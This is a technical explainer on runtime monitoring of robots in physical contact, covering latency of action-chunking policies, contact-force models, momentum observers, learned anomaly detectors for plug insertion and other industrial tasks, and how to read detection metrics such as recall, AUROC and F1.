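# Runtime monitoring of robots in physical contact: anomaly detection, shielding, human handoff and autonomous recovery

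## What a runtime monitor does when a robot touches things

A runtime monitor runs alongside a robot's controller and checks during operation whether the task is going as intended. If it isn't, the monitor changes the robot's next motion, hands control to a person, or has the robot try to return to a state from which it can continue. A simple example is a force limit that halts an arm. More complex monitors compare camera images, forces or planned motions with those expected at that point in the task.

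In contact-rich tasks, such as inserting a plug, wiping a board, pressing a switch, tightening a screw or washing a person's arm, success depends on forces and friction at the point of contact. The program that chooses the robot's actions, called its *policy*, is now often a neural network trained on human demonstrations. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* that nobody typically knows what a robot will do in a state unlike those its developers prepared it for, whether its program is hand-written or learned. This is why there is interest in a runtime monitor, a separate component that detects such states.

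### One plug insertion, from camera to contact force

A robot arm holds a two-pin power plug above an extension socket. It has cameras and a wrist sensor that measures pushes and twists. Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAIA*, recorded plug insertions and other contact tasks with three cameras at 30 images a second and a wrist sensor at 120 readings a second. In this example, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns the images, the arm's joint positions and a written instruction into robot actions.

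VLAs are slow. One round of computation by π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, took about 387 ms in *A2I-VLA* (2026), a study of connector insertion and other contact tasks. The policy therefore issues an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of computing each action separately. The execution horizon (H) is the number of actions the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk (Wen, Xu and colleagues, *VLALagBench*, 2026). The best horizon depends on the task. In *SimpleTouch* (2026), the policy produced 50 actions at a time, and three of four lifting, extracting and placing tasks went better when the robot carried out all 50, but insertion went better when it looked again after 25.

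While a chunk runs, the robot ignores new observations, a weakness that *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) sets out to repair. How old is the information it acts on? Let L be the computing delay, counted in control steps, and let the robot pause while the policy computes. The first action of a chunk then rests on an observation L steps old, the next on one L + 1 steps old, and the last on one L + H − 1 steps old. The average age is

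(H − 1)/2 + L.

With H = 5, steps of 50 ms and a delay of 100 ms (L = 2), that makes 4 steps, or 200 ms. With H = 25 and the delay of 387 ms (about 8 steps), it makes 20 steps, or one second. The effect of old information on success varies considerably by task. In simulated tasks with objects moving at 0.1 m/s, Wen and colleagues found that a delay of 100 ms cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% in another.

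The low-level controller sits below the policy and turns each action, usually a target position, into motor commands at a much higher rate. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 53 learning methods that use touch or force, many of which add a layer between the policy and the controller to correct the policy's actions using fresh contact signals. The choice of controller strongly affects how hard the arm pushes on contact. A *position controller* pushes in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual position. If a hard surface stops the plug while the target moves on, the gap grows and so does the push. An *impedance controller* makes the arm behave like a spring and damper of chosen stiffness around the target. At low stiffness, the arm can lag behind the target without pushing hard. Other designs measure the force and shift the target to reduce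 it; *CW-WAM* (2026) combines slow policy computation with a faster loop of this kind. With any of these controllers, when the plug touches the socket, the wrist sensor measures the contact force and the reading feeds back into the control loop.

The monitor runs alongside this loop, reads the sensors and, in some designs, the planned chunk, and raises an alarm. Grambow and colleagues built one for a plug-insertion task from electric stove assembly. Their learned policy made at most 5 decisions a second, while force and motion signals reached the monitor 500 times a second, so the monitor received at least 100 readings per decision. When it raises an alarm, the arm stops immediately.

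In an *override*, a protective layer replaces or limits the action that the policy proposed. Stopping the robot is the bluntest form, and it is not always safe, since a frozen arm may go on pressing. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) used a governor with force and torque thresholds in 90 trials of connector insertion on a real robot. In a failed run of the plain policy, force spiked sharply during alignment, while the paper's own controller completed alignment and insertion without triggering the governor.

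In a *handoff*, control passes to a person. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when the measured force departs from a predicted one, so a human supervisor need not watch every plug insertion closely. In *recovery*, the robot corrects the problem itself. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, trained a detector on camera images from a policy's normal runs and let it trigger recovery behaviours, which raised the success rate in a door-handle task and an object-placing task when something or someone interfered. Those tasks are mostly reaching and placing, where the robot usually has more time to back off than when a plug is already pressing against its socket.

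### Why contact leaves so little time

The simplest model of contact is a spring. Vuong and Pham (2023), in *Contact Reduction with Bounded Stiffness for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robot Assembly*, write the force as the stiffness of the surroundings times the distance that the robot has moved past the point of first touch. They add that a position-controlled robot is usually much stiffer than what it touches, so that a very small position error may produce a huge force. If the robot keeps moving at speed v for a time t after touch, against a stiffness k, the force reaches about

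F = k · v · t.

If the plug approaches slowly, at 0.05 m/s, and k is 20,000 N/m (20 N per millimetre), a robot that reacts 200 ms after contact has pressed on for 10 mm, and the force has reached 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kg. If it reacts after 20 ms, it has pressed on for 1 mm and the force is 20 N. The average age of the observation in the milder of the two examples above is 200 ms, so a robot that relies on its policy to notice the contact may well react late enough to reach the higher force.

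*SafePR* (2025) uses a limit of 280 N for brief contact with a human hand and 140 N for sustained contact, such as when a hand is caught. Under these limits, a force of 200 N is allowed only if the contact is brief.

The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption of stiff position control. If the arm instead uses an impedance controller with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the controller and the contact act as two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of 2,000 × 20,000 / 22,000, or about 1,800 N/m. Even with the slow reaction, the contact force then reaches only 18 N. A softer controller therefore allows a slower monitor, but a soft arm tracks its path less exactly and may fail to seat a tight plug.

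The spring formula also leaves out the impact. When an arm with effective mass m strikes the spring at speed v, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is stored in the spring, which gives a peak force of v√(km). For 5 kg at 0.05 m/s, that is about 16 N, reached some 25 ms after touch. At this speed the continued push is the greater danger. At higher speeds the impact matters more, and only the fastest monitors can react in time. *An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2021) also found in measurements that impact force is proportional to approach speed, and uses this relationship to set the approach speed.

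Robots can react to contact within tens of milliseconds. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), a robot that struck or clamped a soft traffic cone detected the contact after 9 to 58 ms, and the force peaked at 80 N in one fast collision. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a robot moving at about 0.4 m/s began to react after 15 to 18 ms and limited the force to 70 N by retracting. Its controller had a stiffness of only 2 N/mm, so the spring formula predicts a force of about 14 N in that time. The robot's moving mass probably accounts for much of the remaining force.

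Contact also changes how the arm moves very suddenly. Nothing resists the arm in free space, and a controller that works well there may behave badly a millisecond after the arm touches something. *Switching control for tracking of a hybrid position-force trajectory* (2015) describes an arm that should press on a stiff surface with up to 7 N for 0.15 s. The arm arrives with some speed, produces a large force peak, rebounds, and keeps bouncing for the whole interval. More damping during contact stops the bouncing but doesn't remove the first peak. Monitoring contact is difficult because a successful touch produces a sudden jump in force, just as a failure can.

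Cameras do not help much at the decisive moment either. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) describes how the body of a plug hides the socket's holes from the wrist camera just when alignment matters. In *TacForcing*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared sensor signals at the start of a chunk with those 1.17 s later, while a robot hand squeezed a dropper. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for representations that point the same way and 1 for those that have nothing in common. The distance was about 0.005 for the cameras and about 0.55 for the touch sensors, so the camera view hardly changed while the contact changed a great deal. This is a single episode, and the two distances come from different learned representations, so their ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more the contact changed.

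Force signals also need interpretation, because nobody knows the friction in advance. *Enhancing Robustness in Robot-Environment Interactions through Passive Compliant Degrees of Freedom* (2026) notes that engineers rarely know stiffness and damping exactly either, and that a controller that suits one surface may overshoot or oscillate on another. A plug needs a sustained push to overcome the grip of the socket, so a high force may be normal. The direction of the force is more informative than its size. *Imp-ACT* (2026) separates the force along the insertion axis, which the task requires, from the sideways force √(Fx² + Fy²), which mainly reflects misalignment and rubbing against the socket walls. A monitor with a single limit on total force would not distinguish the two.

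### Anomaly, task failure, hazard and novelty

So far "going wrong" has meant several things. An *anomaly* is a local deviation from how the interaction should evolve, whatever the final outcome. A *task failure* is an episode that ends without reaching its goal. Qiao and colleagues, who study anomaly prediction, insist on this distinction. In their recordings, which people labelled image by image, a successful run may contain an anomaly from which the robot recovered, and a failed run may look normal for a long time before it fails.

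A *hazard* is a state that can injure a person or damage the robot or its surroundings. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use a broader idea of safety that also covers dangerous instructions and irreversible task states, but they too stress that unsafe behaviour can persist while the task nominally succeeds. A situation is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which a policy or monitor was trained, which does not by itself imply harm.

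Four cases pull these notions apart.

| Case | Anomaly | Task failure | Hazard | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plug jams at low force, then slips in | yes | no | no | no |
| The robot inserts a wrong but fitting part smoothly | no | yes | no | no |
| A robot wipes a person's arm clean but presses too hard, as it did in training | no | no | yes | no |
| The same task on a new tablecloth | no | no | no | yes |

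The entries depend on the details. A jam at high force can break the socket, which makes it a hazard too, and a wrong part may become a hazard when someone switches on the current.

A detector for one column of the table cannot be relied on for the others. A monitor that has learned the usual forces of a plug insertion will detect the jam but miss the wrong part, because the forces are normal. A similar monitor for wiping will miss the hard wipe, because that pressure was normal in its training data. An inspection of the finished connection would find the wrong part, though only after the insertion, and an inspection of the clean arm would miss the hard wipe. A force limit chosen to protect skin would catch the hard wipe but might also interrupt every good insertion of a stiff plug. A detector of unfamiliar images would respond to the tablecloth and probably to nothing else in the table.

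In practice, unfamiliarity is often mistaken for danger because it is easier to measure. Qiao and colleagues point out that departures from the training data may come from harmless variation in speed, contact timing or object position. When Grambow and colleagues ran their monitor live, a different starting pose of the arm was enough to cause false alarms.

### Counting misses, false alarms and warning time

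All the usual measures of a detector depend on what it is supposed to detect. The following invented counts are for 1,000 plug insertions with a force monitor.

| What happened | Runs | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Right plug, seated without trouble | 930 | 19 |
| Jam that cleared itself, plug seated | 40 | 36 |
| Jam that did not clear, plug not seated | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong plug, inserted smoothly | 10 | 0 |

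A *miss* is a bad event without an alarm, and *recall* is the share of bad events that raise one. A *false alarm* is an alarm during a run that needed no intervention. Suppose the operator cares about task failures, and the monitor catches 18 of 30 and misses 12, so recall is 60%. Of the 970 runs that would have succeeded anyway, 55 set off a false alarm, or 5.7%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are justified, here 18 of 73 alarms, or about 25%.

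If jams bend the pins and the operator wants every one interrupted, all 60 jams count as bad events. The monitor catches 54 of them, so recall is 90%. Only 19 of the other 940 runs give a false alarm (2%), and precision rises to 74%. The monitor and its alarms have not changed. Published recall figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition of a bad event.

Accuracy, the share of runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is misleading here. As a detector of task failures, this monitor is right in 933 of 1,000 runs, while one that never gives an alarm is right in 970.

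A monitor with low precision often interrupts people needlessly. In the plug-insertion study with the human supervisor, four kinds of alarm all reached 100% recall on a two-pin plug. The alarm based on force-prediction error also had 100% precision, but the other three had only 36% to 50%, so at least half of their calls for help were needless.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. For example, three bad runs might score 9, 6 and 3, and four good runs 5, 4, 2 and 1. The bad run scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a bad run and a good run, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random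 guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Grambow and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.98 for a connector of the wrong size. This is consistent with what the table of cases says about wrong parts, because their connector was too small to go in fully and so changed the forces, which a wrong connector that fits would not do. Their results also show that a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly if its threshold is badly chosen. When a person pushed the arm, the score separated bad runs from good ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. Yet the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54 out of 100 with a threshold derived from normal runs alone, compared with 99 with the best threshold for that failure. Finding a good threshold normally requires examples of the failures the monitor is meant to detect.

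The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per window or per run. Grambow and colleagues classify short windows of the signal rather than whole runs. Their plug insertions lasted 43 s on average, and a window of 100 readings covers 0.2 s, so an average run contains about 215 windows even without overlap. A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would therefore mean about two false alarms per insertion.

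*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Qiao and colleagues measure it from the start of a warning that persists until the anomaly begins, so a brief flicker of the score doesn't count. They report the median over only the anomalies that had such a warning, so a monitor that anticipates very few anomalies could still show a long lead time. Many monitors have no lead time because they detect an anomaly only once it has started. With thresholds tuned to each failure, the monitor for the stove plugs responded on average 31 ms after the marked start of a misalignment and 53 ms after the marked start of a wrong-connector failure. At 0.05 m/s against a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, the spring formula gives a force of 53 N after 53 ms.

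The lead time a warning must give depends on the response. A warning 300 ms ahead is ample for a controller that reacts within 20 ms, but too short for a policy that needs 387 ms to compute its next action chunk. A person who has to look up, understand the scene and take hold of the controls will usually need even longer.

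## Detecting abnormal contact from force and motion signals

A wrist sensor measures only forces applied beyond the wrist, so it may register nothing when the robot's elbow strikes a shelf or a person leans on its forearm. Such contact still changes how much torque the joint motors need. Model-based detectors compute the torque that the motion should take, compare it with the torque the motors supply, and attribute the difference to contact. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, compare five detectors of this kind and prefer the momentum observer. Commercial arms such as KUKA's iiwa and ABB's YuMi use their methods.

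### The momentum observer

The equation of motion of an arm is

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + τ_ext.

Here q holds the joint angles, q̇ and q̈ their velocities and accelerations, M(q) the arm's inertia in its present posture, C(q, q̇)q̇ the centrifugal and Coriolis torques, and g(q) the torques due to gravity. The right side contains the motor torques τ and the torques τ_ext that outside contact produces at the joints. The equation omits friction, which comes in later. Solving it directly for τ_ext requires the joint accelerations, but robots typically measure only joint angles, and differentiating a noisy angle twice makes the noise much worse.

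The generalized momentum p = M(q)q̇ needs only velocities. Its rate of change is ṗ = Mq̈ + Ṁq̇. Substituting Mq̈ from the equation of motion, and using the identity Ṁ = C + Cᵀ, gives

ṗ = τ − β + τ_ext, with β = g − Cᵀq̇.

The observer now computes a second momentum in software, p̂, and corrects it with a signal r, the *residual*:

dp̂/dt = τ − β + r, with r = K(p − p̂).

K is a positive gain, one number for each joint, and p̂ starts out equal to p. Differentiating r and inserting the two rates of change makes τ and β cancel:

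ṙ = K(ṗ − dp̂/dt) = K(τ_ext − r).

So r always moves towards the external torque, and moves faster the further away it is. This is a first-order filter. If a contact suddenly adds a constant torque, then r(t) = τ_ext(1 − e^(−Kt)), which reaches 63% of the true value after 1/K seconds. De Luca's lecture slides, *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, describe experiments on a small two-joint arm with K = 50 per second, a time constant of 20 ms. The method began as a way to detect motor faults, and it also detects collisions because a collision is, mathematically, another unexplained torque. In one of the experiments, a motor lost 10% of its power, and the fault was visible in the residual but not in the plotted joint positions.

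The observer computes a separate residual for each joint, so it can also show roughly where contact occurred. A push on the third link loads the first three joints and leaves the residuals of the later ones at zero. The observer works even when the arm is still, as it can be when pressing on a jammed plug. A simpler observer that tracks the arm's energy cannot detect the contact in that case, because a force transfers no energy to an arm that isn't moving.

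Some contacts cannot be detected from joint torques. For example, a force along a fully stretched arm passes into the structure without producing torque at any joint. Even when a contact is detected, joint torques may not determine its exact location. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) considers a two-joint leg moving in a plane, where a point contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position) but the joints supply only two measurements. The paper therefore adds a force/torque sensor.

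### Gain, noise and threshold

In practice r is never exactly zero, so the detector needs a threshold θ. After a sudden constant torque, r crosses it at

t = −ln(1 − θ/τ_ext) / K.

With θ = 2 N m and K = 50, a contact torque of 10 N m triggers the alarm after 4.5 ms and one of 2.5 N m after 32 ms, but one of 1.9 N m never triggers it. Raising K to 150, the value Haddadin and colleagues used in a simulation, shortens the first two times to 1.5 and 11 ms.

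A steadily growing force is a harder case, because r lags the true torque by about 1/K. In the stiff plug insertion described earlier, force grew by 1 N per millisecond. With K = 50, the estimate would lag by about 20 ms and so be about 20 N too low.

A very large gain K amplifies noise in r, because K multiplies the measured momentum and with it any fast noise in the joint velocities. According to *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025), a badly chosen gain can, in extreme cases, produce false contact alarms that make the robot less efficient. The paper adds inertial sensors to ease the conflict between speed and robustness.

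Model errors also enter r directly. Friction causes the worst of them because it changes with load, temperature and time. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) models the estimated external force as the sum of the collision force and all other disturbances, and tries to separate the two. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by letting the robot move without contact for a sufficiently long time, recording the largest residual at each joint, and adding a margin. This keeps false alarms rare, but the detector may miss light contacts and respond late to soft ones.

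Model errors mostly change slowly, at the pace of the arm's motion, whereas a hard impact is abrupt. Filtering out the slow part of the residual therefore allows a tighter threshold for impacts, but the slow part still has to go to a separate detector, or a gradual squeeze would go unnoticed. A detector can also require the signal to persist. De Luca's detector, in the experiment with the weak motor, waited until the residual had stayed above its threshold for 20 ms. *TATIC* (2026), a system that interprets people's physical corrections of a robot, similarly waits for a set number of consecutive samples. On the stiff socket, the force rises by another 20 N during a 20 ms wait.

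### Intended and accidental contact

Even a perfect residual combines all external torques. When a robot wipes a board, the residual is nonzero because the board pushes back, and it changes again if a person guides the arm or bumps into it. Haddadin and colleagues therefore treat whether a contact was accidental or intentional as a separate question. Answering it requires knowledge of the situation, unlike detecting the contact, locating it or estimating its force.

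How abruptly the force changes can help distinguish a bump from a guiding hand, since a bump usually has more high-frequency content. This test fails in important cases, such as when a hand is slowly trapped between the arm and a table, which produces a gradual force, or when a plug snaps into place, which produces a sharp one. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) reviews another method, which combines a force sensor at the tool with the motor currents. The robot stops after an accidental collision and yields to an intentional touch.

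A robot can use the current step of its task to judge whether a contact is intended. *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (2020) describes a robot that hands objects to people and opens its gripper when it detects a person pulling on the object. Its program tracks the current step, so it can treat a pull as intended during a handover and unintended at other times. This works as long as people touch the robot only during steps that involve contact.

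Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, address the case where the robot touches its work and a person at the same time. They first run the task a few times without human contact and fit a statistical model of the force to expect at each moment. During operation they subtract the expected torque from the momentum residual and treat the remainder as the person's contribution. One neural network uses the size of this remainder over time to detect whether a person is touching the robot. A second uses the size of the estimated human force to classify the touch as intentional or accidental. After an intentional touch at the tool, the robot follows the hand like a damped mass. After an intentional touch elsewhere, it changes its posture while keeping the tool on its path. After an accidental touch, it moves away.

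Both networks were trained on contacts in free space, so a new task needs a new model of the expected force but no retraining of the networks. The weak point is subtracting the expected force, because it is modeled as a function of time. If the robot reaches the board half a second late, the measured force lacks the board's push when the model predicts it and includes the push when the model predicts none. Either difference could be mistaken for contact with a person. The networks tolerate some timing error, but a learned policy whose timing varies from run to run will produce more of it than a fixed trajectory.

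Other systems let an operator switch on a mode that treats touch as guidance. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching and adjusting robot skills, estimates contact forces along the whole arm and ignores anything below 7 N. For each direction of motion, it adds the energy from a person's push to a virtual store that leaks steadily, and it uses this energy to recognise guidance. The robot's collision stop is off in this mode because every correction would otherwise halt the arm, so the person lacks this usual protection while handling the robot. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also uses contact force to infer how the person wants the robot to move. A system that treats every push as guidance will also treat someone stumbling against the robot as guidance, unless something else filters out such contact.

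The same ambiguity arises in contact between a robot and an object. *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that a large force can mean a movement has ended correctly, as when a door reaches its stop or a peg reaches the bottom of its hole. A momentum observer would output the same torque if the peg had jammed halfway.

### Learning normal contact from successful runs

A monitor can also work without a model of the robot's physics, by recording successful runs of a task and looking for departures from them. Industrial robots have long had a crude version called the *torque tube*, which records the motor torques along a trajectory, possibly several times, and raises an alarm when the torques in a later run leave a band around the recorded values. This method accounts for friction automatically, but it works only if the robot repeats the trajectory exactly.

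*VTouch++* (2026) uses an even simpler method, a statistical threshold, to find anomalies in a dataset of two-armed manipulation. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each sensor channel over a sliding window and flags readings more than n standard deviations from the mean. If normal readings followed a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations would flag 0.27% of them, which is more than one a second on a channel that delivers 500 readings a second. The threshold would also flag first contact, even when nothing was wrong.

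A *hidden Markov model* represents a task as a series of stages, such as approach, touch and withdrawal, that the sensors do not measure directly. Each stage has typical readings and a probability of leading to each of the others. After the model is fitted to successful runs, the monitor uses it to compute the likelihood of each new sequence of readings and raises an alarm when that likelihood is unusually low.

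In *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) compared a neural network with their own earlier detector of this type. A PR2, a large two-armed research robot, fed 24 able-bodied people, who kept their upper bodies still to imitate limited mobility. Of the 1,555 feeding runs, 352 came from eight people eating yogurt, and 160 of these had a staged anomaly while 192 were normal. The 12 types of anomaly included touching the robot, eating aggressively, colliding with the spoon, a covered face, a noisy room and a frozen system. The other 1,203 runs, with the remaining 16 people and a wider choice of food and cutlery, were all normal and were used for preliminary training. They included 428 in which an experimenter fed herself or himself.

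Their network reads 17 signals 20 times a second: sound energy, three force components, seven joint torques, and the positions of the spoon and mouth. It compresses them to three numbers, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) component to carry information from earlier readings. It then reconstructs a mean and a spread for every signal from those three numbers. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual reading under that reconstruction. Some stages of feeding are harder to reconstruct than others, so another model predicts the normal score for the current stage, and the alarm goes off when the actual score exceeds this prediction by a chosen constant.

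The researchers tested each participant with a detector trained on data from the other seven. The network reached an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.808 for the next best method on the same 17 signals. With four hand-designed features instead of the raw signals, the network scored 0.856 and the hidden Markov detector scored 0.812. The network's increase from 0.856 to 0.871 cannot be attributed to the richer signals alone, because the researchers also added the preliminary training data. Participants produced many of the anomalies on instruction, so the study does not show how well the detector would handle the involuntary movements of people who need such a robot.

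### Reconstruction error, step by step

Grambow and colleagues' detector uses the same principle without the memory. It is a *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. For plug insertion, the input is a window of 100 consecutive readings of 11 signals: tool position, force and velocity in three directions each, and the positions of the two gripper fingers. The encoder reduces these 1,100 numbers to 15, and the decoder reconstructs the full window from them. The network is trained only on normal runs, so it becomes good at reconstructing the patterns that occur in them.

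The error for each signal is the mean absolute difference between the actual and the restored values. Suppose a window has four readings. A normal insertion gives forces of 2, 4, 6 and 8 N, and the network restores 2.5, 4, 5.5 and 8 N, so the error is 0.25 N. A jam gives 2, 9, 12 and 12 N. The network has not been trained on anything similar, so it restores values closer to those of a normal insertion, 2.5, 5, 7 and 9 N, and the error rises to 3.1 N.

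The threshold for each signal is the largest error on normal runs held back from training, and one signal above its threshold is enough for an alarm. This is the same recipe as the one for the momentum residual, and it has the same drawback: a single odd but harmless run can raise the threshold for good. (Conformal calibration, a more careful way to set a threshold from held-out runs, attaches a stated error rate to it.)

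### The same detector on three industrial tasks

Grambow and colleagues (*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2026) tested this detector on three tasks, each with a different controller. A learned policy inserted the stove plugs, a task the study calls cabling, while a position-controlled arm screwed together battery housings and a force-controlled arm polished aluminium castings. The researchers trained a separate model for each task. Cabling had 20 normal and 50 anomalous runs, screwing had 140 and 40, and polishing had 30 and 50.

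The force range in the table is the average span of forces in a run. For each fault, the table gives two F1 scores out of 100, one with the threshold from normal runs and one with the best threshold for that fault.

| Task (normal force range) | Fault | Force range | AUROC | F1, threshold from normal runs | F1, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling (7 N) | Person pushes the arm | 8 N | 1.00 | 54 | 99 |
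| | Misaligned plug | 11 N | 0.98 | 72 | 75 |
| | Wrong target pose | 6 N | 0.78 | 21 | 52 |
| | Wrong connector | 11 N | 0.98 | 71 | 81 |
| | Missing plug | 0.2 N | 0.99 | 89 | 100 |
| Screwing (37 N) | Missing screw | 27 N | 0.52 | 77 | 88 |
| | Blocked hole | 31 N | 0.96 | 67 | 93 |
| | Misaligned screwdriver | 32 N | 0.97 | 58 | 87 |
| | Missing thread | 33 N | 0.84 | 53 | 68 |
| Polishing (28 N) | Person pushes the arm | 36 N | 0.93 | 39 | 82 |
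| | Different surface | 28 N | 0.27 | 38 | 93 |
| | Wrong sandpaper | 32 N | 0.14 | 44 | 93 |
| | Displaced part | 28 N | 0.37 | 33 | 95 |
| | Simulated defect | 31 N | 0.71 | 56 | 57 |

Grambow and colleagues attribute the poor polishing results to the size of the normal variation. Force has a variance of 28 N² (a standard deviation of 5.3 N) in normal polishing, but only 3 N² (1.7 N) in normal cabling. If force readings followed a bell curve and a fault shifted their average by 4 N, a detector using a single reading would have an AUROC of about 0.95 in cabling and 0.70 in polishing. A displaced part is even harder to detect, because its force range and variance both equal the normal values to the nearest whole number.

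Detection depends on more than force range. In cabling, a push by a person hardly widens the range because it lasts only a moment of a long run, yet the detector separates it from normal operation almost perfectly. The push changes the shape of the signal within a window, which is what the network reconstructs.

Variance also doesn't explain an AUROC far below 0.5. A fault that left no trace in the signals would give 0.5, the chance level. The value of 0.14 for the wrong sandpaper means that the faulty case scored lower than the normal one in 86% of pairs, so the signals did differ, and the network restored the faulty ones more accurately. Reversing the score would give 0.86, but nobody would know to reverse it without examples of the fault. There were about ten runs per fault, if the 50 were evenly divided, so some other difference between recording sessions could also be responsible.

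The missing screw lowers the force range by a sizeable 10 N, but the robot also meets little resistance during part of every normal run, so a low-force window looks normal on its own. The failure is abnormal because the expected resistance never comes, and a detector that judges each window separately cannot detect that. The missing plug was probably detected through the gripper signal, since the fingers close to a different width when they hold nothing or the wrong object. The screwing detector had no gripper signal.

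Longer windows help where timing matters. For the wrong target pose, windows of 50 and 100 readings gave an average AUROC below 0.4, and only a window of 500 readings, or one second, reached 0.78. Across all cabling faults, the AUROC rose from 0.73 with two training demonstrations to 0.86 with ten, then fell to 0.78 with 15 and 20. Grambow and colleagues suspect that some demonstrations were of lower quality and that adding more increases variation, which makes the detector less sensitive.

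### Why the F1 scores and latencies need care

Even with one threshold tuned on all the recorded cabling faults, the F1 score was only 39 for a person's push and 24 for a misaligned plug, despite the high AUROC. Different faults need different thresholds, but in operation the threshold has to be set before the type of fault is known.

Polishing shows the reverse, with high F1 scores and a very low AUROC. The F1 score ignores normal windows that correctly trigger no alarm. If a share s of the windows is faulty, a detector that raises an alarm on every window has perfect recall and a precision of s, so its F1 score is 2s/(1 + s), or about 95 out of 100 when s = 0.9. The wrong sandpaper or a displaced part makes the whole run abnormal, so most of the windows in such a test may well be faulty. Grambow and colleagues themselves suspect that the F1 score gives false alarms too little weight.

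Another reason to doubt the detection times is that an operator marked the start of each anomaly by hand as it happened, while the sensors delivered a reading every 2 ms. These labels are not precise enough to support an average latency of 3 ms for a person's push or 0 ms for a missing plug. Grambow and colleagues attribute the zeros to inconsistent labelling. They also suspect that false alarms shortened some of the other times, since an alarm that is already on when the fault begins counts as an instant detection. The delays given earlier for misaligned plugs and wrong connectors depend on the same labels.

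### Telling a seated plug from a blocked one

Newer detectors are trained on labelled contact events to distinguish cases that force alone cannot. In *CoTacWAM* (2026), a robot-control system that combines vision and touch, the detector must distinguish a plug that has seated from one that is pressing against the face of the socket. Both produce high resistance, so the detector also uses whether the preceding motion was making progress. A small recurrent network on the robot's controller computes a failure score from the forces and torques measured by touch sensors on both sides of the gripper and from the recent motion of the joints and gripper. The network is trained separately from the policy, on labelled contact and motion events for the task. Because it uses signals over a period of time, brief force peaks and pauses no longer trigger it.

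The choice of sensor limits which kinds of abnormal contact a detector can identify. Shan and colleagues explain that wrist and joint sensors measure overall force and torque, while touch sensors on the fingers measure local pressure and deformation. A map of steady pressure can still miss the onset of slip, which shows up in vibration or rapid changes in stress. Losing a sensor can also reduce accuracy considerably. In an offline test of *CoTacWAM*'s separate estimates of contact, accuracy was 99.9% with both touch pads but 87.7% with the right pad alone.

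Labels remain the bottleneck. Qiao and colleagues, whose model forecasts forces, collected 2,852 runs of 18 contact tasks, 1,817 of them with at least one anomaly. People deliberately caused some of the severe and persistent anomalies because a policy running on its own would rarely have produced them. Several annotators checked the labels against video and force signals, which should make the labels more consistent than marks made by one operator during the run. Each label covers one video frame, or 33 ms, so even this dataset is too coarse to distinguish a 3 ms detector response from a 30 ms one.

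## Detecting that a learned policy is failing

A learned policy can fail without producing any unusual force. For example, a gripper might close just beside a cup, lift nothing, then return and close in the same wrong place. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that retry an action in an endless loop like this. A wrist sensor can't detect the miss because the fingers touch nothing, but the finger positions may reveal it, as they probably did for the missing plug in the cabling tests.

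Detectors for learned policies therefore use other evidence: how unfamiliar the scene is, whether successive plans agree, the network's internal activations, or a second model's assessment of the video. A repeated missed grasp is hard for many of them to detect because the robot's behavior isn't erratic, and the policy plans nearly the same motion each time it runs on the same scene.

### Unfamiliar scenes and object motion

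FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, learns only from successful runs. They compared several scores computed from a policy's inputs and outputs. The best was a learned density score called logpZO, which measures how typical the encoded observation h is. A network v learns velocities that carry encoded observations to random noise. (This technique, flow matching, also generates the actions in many VLAs.) The score is

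s = ‖h + v(h, 0)‖².

One full step from h would reach h + v(h, 0). If training pairs observations with noise at random, the average destination is zero, so a familiar observation scores close to 0. Training does not make h and v(h, 0) cancel for an unfamiliar observation, so its score is usually higher. Conformal calibration on held-out successful runs then sets the threshold.

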